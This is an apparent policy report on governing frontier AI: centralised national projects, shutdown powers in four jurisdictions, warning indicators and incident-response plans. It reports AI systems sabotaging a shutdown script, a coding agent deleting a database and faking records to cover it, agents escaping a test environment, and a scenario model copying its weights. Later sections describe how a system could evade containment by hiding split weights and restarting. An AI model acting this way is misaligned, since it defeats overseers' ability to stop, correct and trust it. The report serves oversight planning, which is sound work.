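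But the need for better security does not by itself show that the government should run the project. Harris and Harris say that officials could adopt many of their measures without a national project. They also warn that one built with existing components could have Chinese back doors in its data centres. The government could offer its protection to private companies, or require them to meet its standards.

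Better security is less of an answer to the argument from competition, which is that a company that pauses may lose customers and investors to one that does not. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that Anthropic's safety policy at the time let the company lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was getting ahead. A single project could set one threshold for stopping and apply it to all frontier work in the country.

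Fewer projects also mean fewer chances for something to go wrong. If three projects each have an independent 10% chance of losing control of a system, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. This is a good argument only if the merged project is about as safe as each of the three would have been. If it has more computing power, moves faster and faces less criticism, its risk could be well above 10%. The separate risks are also unlikely to be independent, because the companies use similar methods and could all make the same mistake.

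A single project could pool several companies' computing power and extend America's lead over China. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that going faster early on could let the United States slow down later, when the systems become dangerous. But China might respond by merging its own projects, and a government that had justified its project as necessary to win a race would find it politically harder to pause.

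### Power and secrecy

Forethought concludes that centralisation is probably harmful on balance, but stresses that the question is very uncertain. Its main concern is the power of a single project, which would control the most capable AI, work closely with the government and have no domestic competitor. Fewer outsiders would have the expertise to notice if someone had trained its models to be secretly loyal to a person or faction. A well-designed project could have checks and balances, but these would be policies that the project might ignore once it was powerful enough, and it would find a competitor harder to get rid of.

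Private development also puts much power in a few hands. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, compares the heads of leading AI companies to an American president, who alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues that AI is too dangerous to be left to oligarchs. A national project with an independent board might well spread decisions among more people than a company with a dominant chief executive. But a company is at least separate from the government that regulates it. The board of a national project would have to be independent of the state that employed the builders, paid for the work and wanted the result.

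Secrecy would make that harder. The public knows about the intrusion at Hugging Face because the victim announced it, and about the delays in Australia because a senator asked for the emails. In a classified project, the victim might be another government agency, and outside researchers like those who examined OpenAI's agents would need security clearances and permission to publish.

Some oversight is possible even when a programme is classified. The Pentagon's inspector general already reports to Congress twice a year, and the public gets the reports within 60 days, without the material that could harm national security. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) recommends a register of decisions for every government programme that uses frontier AI. Officials could classify an entry's contents but not its existence, so Congress would at least know there was a decision to ask about.

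*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes the philosopher Toby Ord's account of how Soviet spies undermined the Manhattan Project's security. Ord expects key ideas to leak from an AI project too, even with protection like that at Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb. Rivals would then stay close behind, leaving little time for safety research at the end. A secret project could therefore exclude its critics without stopping foreign spies.

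### Rivalry between states

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that a national project would probably alarm other countries, especially if its own government called it a Manhattan Project. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual reason for racing to build superintelligence is also a reason not to race. If the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, rivals have good reason to attack the project before it succeeds. A system that could defeat a superpower's army would also threaten the state that built it if that state lost control. Even if the state kept control, the few people in charge might become too powerful for democracy to survive.

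Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. Each side prefers that both hold back, and will race only if it expects the other to race. The following numbers are invented, and higher ones are better for the country making the choice:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 1 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

If *r* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is the better choice when

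4*r* + (1 − *r*) > 3*r* + 2(1 − *r*)

which means when *r* is above 50%. Inspections and other ways of checking on a rival could raise *r* above that level. But suppose a government thinks that winning the race alone is worth 5 instead of 3. Racing is then better whatever the rival does, and the situation becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

The argument therefore depends on how bad winning would be. Katzke and Futerman think the winner would still face war, loss of control and the end of its own democracy. Someone who expects AI to be easy to control, and trusts the people who would control it, could accept the rest of their analysis and still want to race.

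The United States could try to reassure its rivals that it would never use advanced AI to threaten their survival. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, find such promises hard to make credible. A promise that requires a sacrifice today may mean little to a country that later becomes far more powerful, and a new president may not want to keep it. Making a rival somewhat less afraid may still be enough if the rival is unsure whether AI can give anyone a decisive advantage.

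The fear would remain even if AI stayed in private hands. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. The analysts treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power, and a national project would confirm that suspicion.

Shared control might cause less alarm, at least among allies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a partnership of allied governments and companies that would carry out its largest training runs at one site. It argues that several decision-makers would make the project safer and harder to misuse than a purely national one. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* also prefers a coalition of democracies to a single government, with temporary rules and benefits for countries outside it. Neither plan would do much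 to reassure China unless it believed the promises made to outsiders.

### What states are running in 2026

The United States has not set up a project of the kind Hastings-Woodhouse describes. Its closest equivalent is the Genesis Mission, a programme led by the Department of Energy to speed up scientific research with AI. President Trump created it by executive order in November 2025, with comparisons to the Manhattan Project. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reports 297 projects in the first year. "Super intelligence" in the title just means AI.

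The state and private companies share the work. About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking*. Industry has committed $2.5 billion, partly in computing power and access to its models. The national laboratories also build their own software. *DOE Introduces Advanced Coding Assistants to Accelerate Scientific Research* describes a public set of tools that give AI coding assistants specialist scientific guidance. In 2025 the military also awarded contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In both cases the government relies on models that companies have built.

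A president could stop the Genesis Mission by revoking the order that created it. Congress could refuse to fund it, and both chambers have already rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office. The mission's current funding runs out on 11 December 2026 unless Congress acts. Both steps would be too slow to be much use against a system that had to be stopped the same day. The laboratory or company running the computers could disconnect the system sooner, and a company could withdraw access to its model.

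The mission's director, Darío Gil, is also the department's under secretary for science. He has told FedScoop that the mission needs more money, and *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reports that he has disputed claims that the office is diverting research funds to the mission. If one of the mission's systems developed a serious fault, the official responsible for stopping it might also be asking Congress to expand the programme.

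## Who may order an AI system shut down

When a laboratory's staff distrust their own system, they can disconnect it without asking a court or a minister. Legal powers matter more when the people running a system deny that it is dangerous, or when it runs in another country. British civil servants have written a scenario for 2030 in which both are true.

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five possible futures that departments can use to test their policies. In the fifth, Take-Off, the leading AI system has acquired hidden goals during training and has significant control over critical systems.

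### The British test case

The office developed its first set of scenarios in 2023 with more than 70 experts. They chose five factors that were both important and very uncertain, and described two extreme but plausible outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. The office removed the combinations that made little sense, leaving 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative. For the 2026 edition, the office rewrote the scenarios and added the effect on jobs as a sixth factor. It scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on capability, access to models, security, adoption, job losses and global cooperation.

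Take-Off scores 5 for capability and 1 for both security and cooperation. From 2029, the leading systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The top American companies have merged into a partnership with the US government, which gets each system first. Britain and the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance get limited access several months later, and the public gets access several months after that. China has nationalised its AI sector and is close behind.

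A leaked memo suggests that the system tried to copy its weights to an outside server. But such incidents look isolated, and the fixes seem to work. Nobody can verify the system's reasoning. People still sign off on major decisions, though they almost always accept AI recommendations that they struggle to understand.

The scenario's plot is close to that of *AI 2027*, so it adds little evidence that such events are likely. The Government Office for Science does not estimate probabilities. The scenario leaves out any policy response from the British government so that officials can try out their own. It therefore cannot show whether Britain would respond well or badly.

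To test the law against Take-Off, suppose the system runs in American data centres and helps operate hospitals and power grids in several countries. A government has seen the leaked memo, but nobody has been hurt and the developer denies that anything is wrong. The table shows the legal powers available in early December 2026.

| | Britain | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
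| Must the developer report a loss of control? | No | In California, if it causes death or injury; in New York from 2027; no general federal duty | Yes, if it leads to a serious incident | No specific duty, but network operators must report serious cyber incidents |
| Can the government demand information? | No specific power over developers; a bill would add one | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Can it restrict access? | Only with general emergency powers | Yes, in some cases | Yes | Yes |
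| Can it order a shutdown? | Only with general emergency powers | No clear power | It can demand a recall | Yes, for services in China |
| Who decides? | Ministers | The president, in most cases | The European Commission | Regulators, or the central government in the gravest cases |
| How fast? | Possibly hours | Possibly hours, if an existing power applies | Probably weeks | Possibly hours |

### Britain

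Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies* summarises a September 2025 report by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience on how well prepared Britain was for AI security incidents. According to TIME, the report warned that the government lacked the emergency powers to respond to AI-enabled disasters, such as a terrorist attack or the disruption of critical infrastructure. The think tank wants officials to be able to make technology companies share information and restrict public access to their models in an emergency.

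Ministers have general emergency powers under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. They can issue emergency regulations if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. These regulations can do almost anything that an act of Parliament can. They lapse after 30 days, or sooner if Parliament does not approve them within seven days of receiving them. No government has used this power, even during the Covid-19 pandemic. Ministers must be satisfied that the need is urgent and that existing law may not be enough. That would be hard to justify if the only evidence were a leaked memo that the developer disputes.

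The Communications Act 2003 also lets a minister order Ofcom, the communications regulator, to suspend a network or service to protect public safety or national security. That could cut an AI system's connection, but Parliament wrote the act for telecoms companies, and it gives ministers no authority over an AI model itself.

Several members of Parliament have tried to add a shutdown power to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules for essential services. *Alex Sobel's amendment* would allow regulations that give a minister "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres or the AI systems in them. The Commons debated the bill on 16 June 2026. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* lists three amendments that were put to a vote, and Sobel's is not among them. The Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones then made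 a similar proposal in the House of Lords.

The government rejected the idea in September, arguing that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if the model remained available elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). But a week earlier, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious risks to national security.

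In October the government added its own clause on AI to the bill. The journalist Elle Smith (2026) writes in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and impose sanctions on those that refuse. It could cover a foreign developer because a British energy company uses the developer's model. In *Cyber security*, Miller, whose company monitors AI agents, finds the clause too weak and says that it lets the government gather information after an incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an agent. When an MP asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to answer her in writing.

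These descriptions are compatible if the clause gives ministers wide powers of investigation that they can use only after an incident. Neither describes a power to switch a system off. In the test case, officials might struggle even to ask questions under the clause, because the developer would deny that there had been any loss of control.

Another part of the bill may be more useful. As introduced in November 2025, the bill would let a minister direct regulated bodies to protect themselves against a threat to national security, for example by isolating high-risk systems. A minister could then order British hospitals to disconnect from the suspect system, even without authority over its American developer. The hospitals would need to be able to work without the system, and arranging that would take much longer than giving the order.

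The bill would also require regulated organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. In early December, ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* still described the bill as upcoming. Separately, the government promised in October to look at how organisations could identify and report near misses, in which an agent misbehaves but causes no harm, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). It also said that the National Cyber Security Centre and AISI were considering how to respond to incidents involving autonomous agents.

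A House of Commons committee found ten gaps in British safeguards, including no mandatory incident reporting and no power to halt unsafe development, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The committee proposes a new regulator that could pause risky training and tests, prohibit deployment and suspend services. Ministers would decide which risks society should accept, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the rules. This would separate the people who judge a system's safety from those who order it to stop, though someone would have to bring them together quickly in an emergency.

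On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected dedicated legislation as an answer to the risks of AI. He argued that no single country could eliminate them by law, because the most advanced systems come from the United States, followed by China. In the days before, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, had suggested that developers must allow independent tests of their models, and the prime minister, Andy Burnham, had said that AI had helped attackers disable services at the Department for Work and Pensions.

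Burnham instead wants the G20, a group of major economies, to endorse the principle that people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He has also created a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The committee would give ministers an obvious place to make decisions in an emergency, but no new legal power to carry them out.

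### The United States

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Nobody was hurt in the attack on Hugging Face, so it would not have qualified on that ground.

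Even if nobody is hurt, a developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls or monitoring, provided the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. The memo in Take-Off might describe such deception, but the developer has persuaded itself not to believe it. The law also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government, which could matter a great deal when the developer is in partnership with that government. California can fine a company up to $1 million for a violation, but this law gives it no power to stop the model.

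New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The federal government has no general rule that makes developers report a loss of control, and its emergency powers were written for other purposes:

- The Defense Production Act lets the president demand information from industry. President Biden used it in 2023 to make developers report safety tests of their most powerful models, and President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The act is mainly a tool for getting companies to produce things, so it would be an awkward basis for making one stop.
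- The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block transactions in response to a threat that comes largely from abroad. It would fit a Chinese system better than an American one.
- The Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close wire communication facilities in a war or under threat of war. It is unclear whether a data centre full of AI chips is such a facility.
- The Department of Homeland Security can issue emergency directives to civilian federal agencies. In January 2024 its cybersecurity agency gave them about 48 hours to disconnect vulnerable products made by the software company Ivanti. Such a directive does not bind a private hospital or power company.

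The government can still act fast when a developer complies, as it did in June 2026 when it cut off access to Anthropic's leading models. But restricting customers' access would not stop a system that its developer keeps running internally. In Take-Off, the president would have the same conflict of interest as the FlowGPT cabinet, because the government helps run the project.

Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals, which Transformer compared in December 2026. None is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones, while leaving stronger state laws in place. They differ in how early the government gets involved:

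- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and could limit how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

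Evaluators inside the company would probably help most in Take-Off, because they might see evidence that management had dismissed. Approval before release would not cover internal use, a gap it shares with the voluntary testing scheme of 2026. A separate AI Kill Switch Act is at a very early stage, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill then before Congress. The court requirement would protect companies from arbitrary orders, but the government would struggle to prove the risk from a system that hides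 its aims. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic has said it will rewrite that part.

### The European Union

The EU has the most explicit powers over developers of the four. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones, to report serious incidents without undue delay. These include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, turns this into deadlines for a first report:

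| Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

If the system in Take-Off did copy out its weights, its developer would have five days to report this. Reporting deadlines start when the developer learns that its model was involved, so a company that had accepted an innocent explanation would have nothing to report.

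The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for these models since August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself and ask for access to the source code. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce it. It can also require a developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

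A recall is the closest thing to a shutdown order, but the procedure suits a defective product better than an emergency. The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer, and the act sets no deadline for a decision. Member states may have faster emergency powers. The act also excludes AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it might not cover parts of the system in Take-Off.

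The EU AI Act applies to foreign developers that sell in Europe. The Commission cannot send inspectors to switch off a data centre in Texas, but it can make refusing to comply expensive for a company that wants European customers. An American partnership that put its race with China first might leave the European market.

### China

The Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's central government, issued a new National Emergency Response Plan in February 2025. It includes AI safety among the risks that authorities should prepare for, alongside others such as epidemics and cyberattacks. The plan sorts emergencies into four levels of severity and assigns responsibility to different levels of government, with central authorities coordinating the response to the most severe. It mentions AI only briefly and does not set out a procedure for shutting down an AI system.

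Other Chinese rules give the authorities some of the missing powers. Under 2023 rules on generative AI, regulators can make companies explain their training data and algorithms, and can suspend services offered to the Chinese public. They can also have foreign services blocked if they break Chinese rules. The Cybersecurity Law lets the authorities restrict network communications in a particular area during a major security emergency, if the State Council approves.

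Reporting deadlines for cyber incidents are far shorter than in the West. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had one hour to report serious incidents, and most other network operators have had four. These rules cover cyberattacks, including those by AI agents, but they do not require a developer to report that a model has been deceiving it.

On paper, the Chinese government could probably stop a domestic system faster than any of the others, but it is less certain that it would learn of the problem in time. At the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, the mayor of Wuhan admitted his city had not released information promptly, and said he had needed authorisation to do so. A local official or company that has lost control of a prized AI system would have similar reasons to delay.

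### Orders that stop at the border

The British government's objection to a shutdown power applies most strongly to models that anyone can download. In Open Frontier, another of the Government Office for Science's scenarios, the best freely available models are nearly as good as the closed ones. Operators there sometimes lose control of their systems, which then run large numbers of copies of themselves, gather resources and evade shutdown. An order to one company or one country's data centres would do little to stop such systems.

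The objection is weaker when the danger comes from what a country has connected to the system. Britain could not turn off the partnership's data centres, but it could remove the system's control over British power stations, which would protect them from at least some kinds of harm even if no other country acted. Australia, which plans its own AI safety law for 2027, would be in a similar position with an American system. Supporters of the British amendments would have a better case if they presented the amendments as a way to protect infrastructure in Britain, since the power could never control AI worldwide.

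Even a country with the legal power to order a shutdown might be unable to use it. If a hospital cannot treat patients without the suspect system, a minister may hesitate to disconnect it, even if the law clearly allows it. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* argues that British firms also need to rely less on foreign technology.

Reynolds raised a different worry, that legal demands might lead developers to withhold their best models from Britain. Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* reports him saying that having "no one to regulate" is as bad as having all the companies and no regulation. Smith cites some evidence for this worry from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU.

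Those delays harm defenders, who need the same models as attackers. But the figures concern the ordinary difficulties of doing business under different rules. A power that ministers could use only in a catastrophe adds no paperwork to a normal release, so it might deter developers much less than compulsory testing would. In Take-Off, Britain gets the leading systems months late anyway.

### Mistakes and abuse

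Ordering the shutdown of a safe system can do serious harm. Such mistakes would probably be common, because dangerous systems should be much rarer than suspicious ones. Suppose officials examine 100 suspicious systems, one of which is out of control. Their tests correctly flag a dangerous system 90% of the time and wrongly flag a safe one 5% of the time. If officials ordered every flagged system shut down, they would on average shut down 0.9 dangerous systems and 99 × 0.05 = 4.95 safe ones, so about 85% of their orders would be mistakes.

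A government might accept those odds if the one real case could kill millions of people, but not if every order closed a data centre that also served hospitals and banks. This is a good reason to give officials smaller powers as well, so that they could first suspend a system's control over critical equipment or cut its internet access, and ask for stronger evidence before closing a whole site. Sobel's amendment partly does this by covering individual AI systems as well as data centres.

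A government could also abuse the power. In January 2011, Egypt's government cut off almost all of the country's internet access for about five days to suppress protests. A minister who can close data centres might threaten a company that hosts a newspaper that criticises the government or punish a developer for refusing a government contract.

The definition of an AI system in Sobel's amendment offers little protection against this, because it covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to produce predictions, content or recommendations. That would include a search engine and perhaps a spam filter. Any meaningful limit on the power has to come from the definition of an emergency. According to Computer Weekly, the power would apply to a "catastrophic risk" to people's lives, essential services or national security. The safeguards include notice of an order and the right to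 challenge it in the High Court. Clement-Jones has described his version as a democratically accountable last resort.

In the Take-Off scenario, a warning to the operator might also reach the system, as it could have with Agent-4 in *AI 2027*. A hearing before the shutdown would have the same drawback. The Civil Contingencies Act offers a better model, because it lets ministers act first and answer to Parliament afterwards. A shutdown law could likewise let the government act first, then require a court review within a day or two of the order and compensation for companies the government had wrongly shut down.

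Smith complains that the government introduced its AI clause so late that Parliament would probably have only one real chance to examine it. The complaint is fair and is also a reason to settle the safeguards early. If ministers had to ask for shutdown powers during an emergency, Parliament would have even less time to decide how to limit them.

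## Published plans for responding, up to shutting down networks

A minister who may legally order a shutdown must still decide when to order it, what it should cover and when to end it. Since 2025, researchers have published several plans that could help with these decisions, though none covers an emergency from beginning to end. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) applies to AI the four phases that Chinese emergency planners use for any disaster: prevention, warning, response and recovery. The American and European plans are most useful for warning and response.

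### Warning signs

The Institute for Security and Technology recommends the "indications and warning" method, which dates from the years after the Second World War, when American intelligence agencies wanted early notice of missile launches and troop build-ups. Analysts first list indicators, which are things an enemy might do before attacking. Evidence that one of them is happening is called an indication. One or more indications can trigger a response that officials planned in advance.

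For loss of control, the institute proposes seven indicators:

| Indicator | Meaning | A sign to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Pursuing hidden aims while appearing to follow instructions | Missing or invented accounts of the system's reasoning |
| Manipulation | Exploiting vulnerable people, or working with other AI systems, to gain access or escape controls | Behaviour that changes with how easily a user gives way |
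| Deception | Creating false beliefs by lying or leaving things out | Different answers in tests and in real use |
| Self-preservation | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement | Hidden errors, or a return to old behaviour after a safety update |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Getting tools, data or permissions beyond what people have allowed | Unexpected network connections or requests for access |
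| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursuing an aim that only resembled the intended one in training | Good results in training, then harmful ones in new settings |
| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually losing safe behaviour during use | Changes to the model that nobody recorded |

By February 2026 the institute had found examples of all seven. In one experiment, Palisade Research set up a script that would shut a model down mid-task. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 early trials. Clearer instructions reduced the sabotage but did not eliminate it in every model.

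Since all the indicators have already appeared somewhere, one more example does not show that there is an emergency. The institute therefore adds a scale from 0 to 5. At level 1, the behaviour appears only in research. Level 2 means isolated incidents in real use, and level 3 means consistent patterns across different uses. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, the means of control have fundamentally failed. The institute does not say which level the world has reached.

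The scale is hard to apply even to a small, well-documented case. The coding agent described by Stix and colleagues wiped a live database, created more than 4,000 fake user records to hide the loss, and falsely said that nobody could restore the data. The institute sees deception, self-preservation and scheming in this kind of behaviour. The incident therefore meets most of the conditions for level 4, "severe", although Apollo's researchers class it as only a deviation. The institute does not make clear whether a level requires all of its conditions or only some. The scale also combines how suspicious a system's behaviour is, how common it is and how much harm it has done, but officials would need to know these separately.

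The institute has also left the responses to each level for later publications, but a government could write its own. Under such a plan, the developer's security team might have to investigate an unexplained request for access within an hour. If the system had also altered its logs, the developer would have to tell the government. If a copy of the weights then began leaving the building, staff would cut the connection without waiting for an explanation.

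The institute acknowledges three limits: loss of control may happen in a way nobody has thought of, the system may already be in use everywhere by level 4, and AI can act faster than people can respond. A deceptive system may also need few visible preparations, whereas an army can hardly invade without moving fuel and troops. The system could also read the published list of signs. Resource acquisition is probably the most dependable of the seven signs, because a system needs computers to run many copies of itself, and the owners of those computers can check how they are being used.

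### Who has to act on a warning

When Somani and colleagues reviewed emergency preparedness for RAND in July 2025, they found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Companies' safety policies differed on how to escalate. Detection relied mostly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking, and anyone could modify an open model without supervision.

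Published plans recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. Governments should track large computing resources, consider making incident reports mandatory, and protect employees who raise concerns. Developers should write escalation procedures and practise them regularly. They should also prepare fast, flexible containment measures, because ordinary defences such as firewalls may not be enough. Containment may fail altogether if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

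Some governments have since introduced reporting duties, but there is still no common threshold for declaring an emergency. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* defines an AI catastrophe as an event that could be expected to kill at least dozens of people or cause billions of dollars in damage. This definition is consistent with the top tier of China's plan for natural disasters and with the definition of catastrophic risk in California's Senate Bill 53. It is a reasonable way to decide which risks deserve the most preparation, but it would often trigger action too late, because officials in the first hours may have evidence of what a system is doing but no good estimate of the harm.

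Stix and colleagues, at Apollo Research, recommend limiting where an AI system is used, what tools and resources it can reach, and what it has permission to do before any incident occurs. For example, a hospital could let an agent suggest a rota but give it no way to change patient records or open an outside connection. The hospital can do this today without knowing anything about the agent's aims. If AI systems nevertheless become able to cause a disaster, they want developers and governments to maintain testing, monitoring, deployment rules and emergency plans indefinitely.

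This is sensible advice for ordinary AI users, who often give agents more access than they need. It is less reliable against very capable agents, such as those that got out of OpenAI's test environment in July 2026.

Developers are the most likely to see an incident first, but few of the leading ones have published a plan for shutting down a model that resists control. SecureWorld's *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Exposes a Real AI Containment Gap* attributes this finding to Guidelight AI Standards, an organisation that studies safety practices at AI companies. A company may keep its plan secret, perhaps so that its models cannot learn it from the internet, but then outsiders cannot know whether the plan would work.

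OpenAI's 30-minute rule is meant to stop suspicious runs quickly. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that Anthropic has focused more on testing whether its AI monitors can detect sabotage at all than on shutting systems down automatically. A company needs both effective monitoring and a way to stop runs quickly, since OpenAI lacked adequate monitoring in July and its automatic shutdown failed in September.

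### Companies plan for the political aftermath

Executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have been privately preparing for a public revolt after an AI disaster, according to an October 2026 Axios report that appears in Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026). They think the most likely disaster is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Either escaped agents or a person misusing an available model could cause it. Many industry insiders expected a major event within six to 12 months.

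The planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. Executives see no chance of new regulation passing before a disaster, but want to influence the laws politicians turn to afterwards. One bipartisan proposal would require a kill switch on advanced AI, though NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident* notes that experts have questioned whether shutting down all AI systems is practical.

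OpenAI confirmed that its teams work through a range of scenarios but said it did not consider them inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* notes that Anthropic lists existential risk to humanity among the main risks in its IPO prospectus.

These accounts all come from one report based largely on unnamed insiders, so they are weak evidence about how well the companies have prepared their engineers. It is also reasonable for the companies to prepare for political questions, because Congress will need technical advice after a disaster and they know their systems best. But a company whose model had caused the disaster would have a strong interest in how Congress assigned the blame. Lawmakers would depend less on its account if they had already learned the basics from someone else.

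### Accidents and adversaries

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) gives the most detailed framework for responding after control is lost. Gruetzemacher, who also led the study of the Intelligence Rising games, uses the strict definition of loss of control, under which regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. If it is impossible, no response plan can help, and the only useful work is prevention. If it is extremely costly, the right response depends on whether the loss of control is accidental or adversarial.

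In an accidental case, people lose control because of how systems interact or how much society depends on them. Trading agents might react to one another too fast for anyone to intervene, or officials might rely on AI for so long that they forget how to work without it. In an adversarial case, a system intentionally undermines human control.

Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers for accidents. These are automatic mechanisms that engineers install in advance, like the rules that halt share trading when prices fall too fast or the systems that shut down a nuclear reactor. They separate machines that are affecting one another, give people time to investigate, and are easy to reset. If a breaker fails, it should leave the machines disconnected.

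Responding to an adversary requires deliberate escalation, because the adversary will adapt to whatever people do. Officials would begin with limited measures and move to harsher ones, with more senior people authorising each step. They would keep every restriction in place until they had verified that the threat was gone. The idea of a ladder of escalating steps comes from nuclear strategy, where it serves partly to signal to an enemy, but here its purpose is to keep the response in proportion.

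Both kinds of response come in three classes of severity:

| Class | Accidental | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| 0: measures affecting at most one data centre | Automatic kill switches, isolation, points where a person must approve the next step | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using other AI against the system |
| 1: substantial restrictions on infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, dividing national networks, limits on computing power | Network shutdowns, denying the system computing power, coordinated international action |
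| 2: widespread shutdown of critical infrastructure | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, cutting links across borders | Shutting down power and industrial production despite catastrophic harm |

The measures target the data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity that an AI system needs to operate on a large scale. Gruetzemacher lists these roughly from least to most harmful for people to lose. Electricity comes last because cutting it could stop medical equipment, water and food supplies for enormous numbers of people.

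Class 0 fits the strict definition of loss of control poorly, since it includes incidents that a developer can easily stop without help, but it is still important in practice. Gruetzemacher thinks that without major new regulation, only the developers are likely to be able to stop an adversarial system at this stage. The best opportunity to stop a capable system may be a short period after it escapes, before it has set up backups elsewhere. A large number of weaker agents that copy themselves could also be hard to remove if they had spread to many kinds of device.

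Gruetzemacher suggests choosing a class by comparing the damage from the incident with the damage the response would do. The damage from the incident should include what officials expect the response to prevent, not only what has already happened. Suppose a network shutdown would cost $10 billion. If an incident has done $1 billion of damage and the total is doubling daily, it will pass $10 billion in less than four days. Waiting until then to shut down the network would mean suffering both losses. But if the incident has already done $10 billion of damage and has stopped by itself, a shutdown may achieve nothing.

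### Removing the threat before lifting restrictions

A contained AI system may start again as soon as people reconnect the machines it was using. Gruetzemacher therefore treats removing the threat as a separate stage between containment and recovery.

After an accident, containment may only require engineers to switch off the mechanism that let the systems affect one another. An adversary, however, could prepare for containment. Gruetzemacher imagines a system that splits its weights into pieces and hides them on many people's phones and home computers. A small program monitors the news, and when it finds reports that governments are lifting restrictions, it reassembles the pieces and restarts the system. The new copy would run slowly, but it would have information about why the previous attempt failed.

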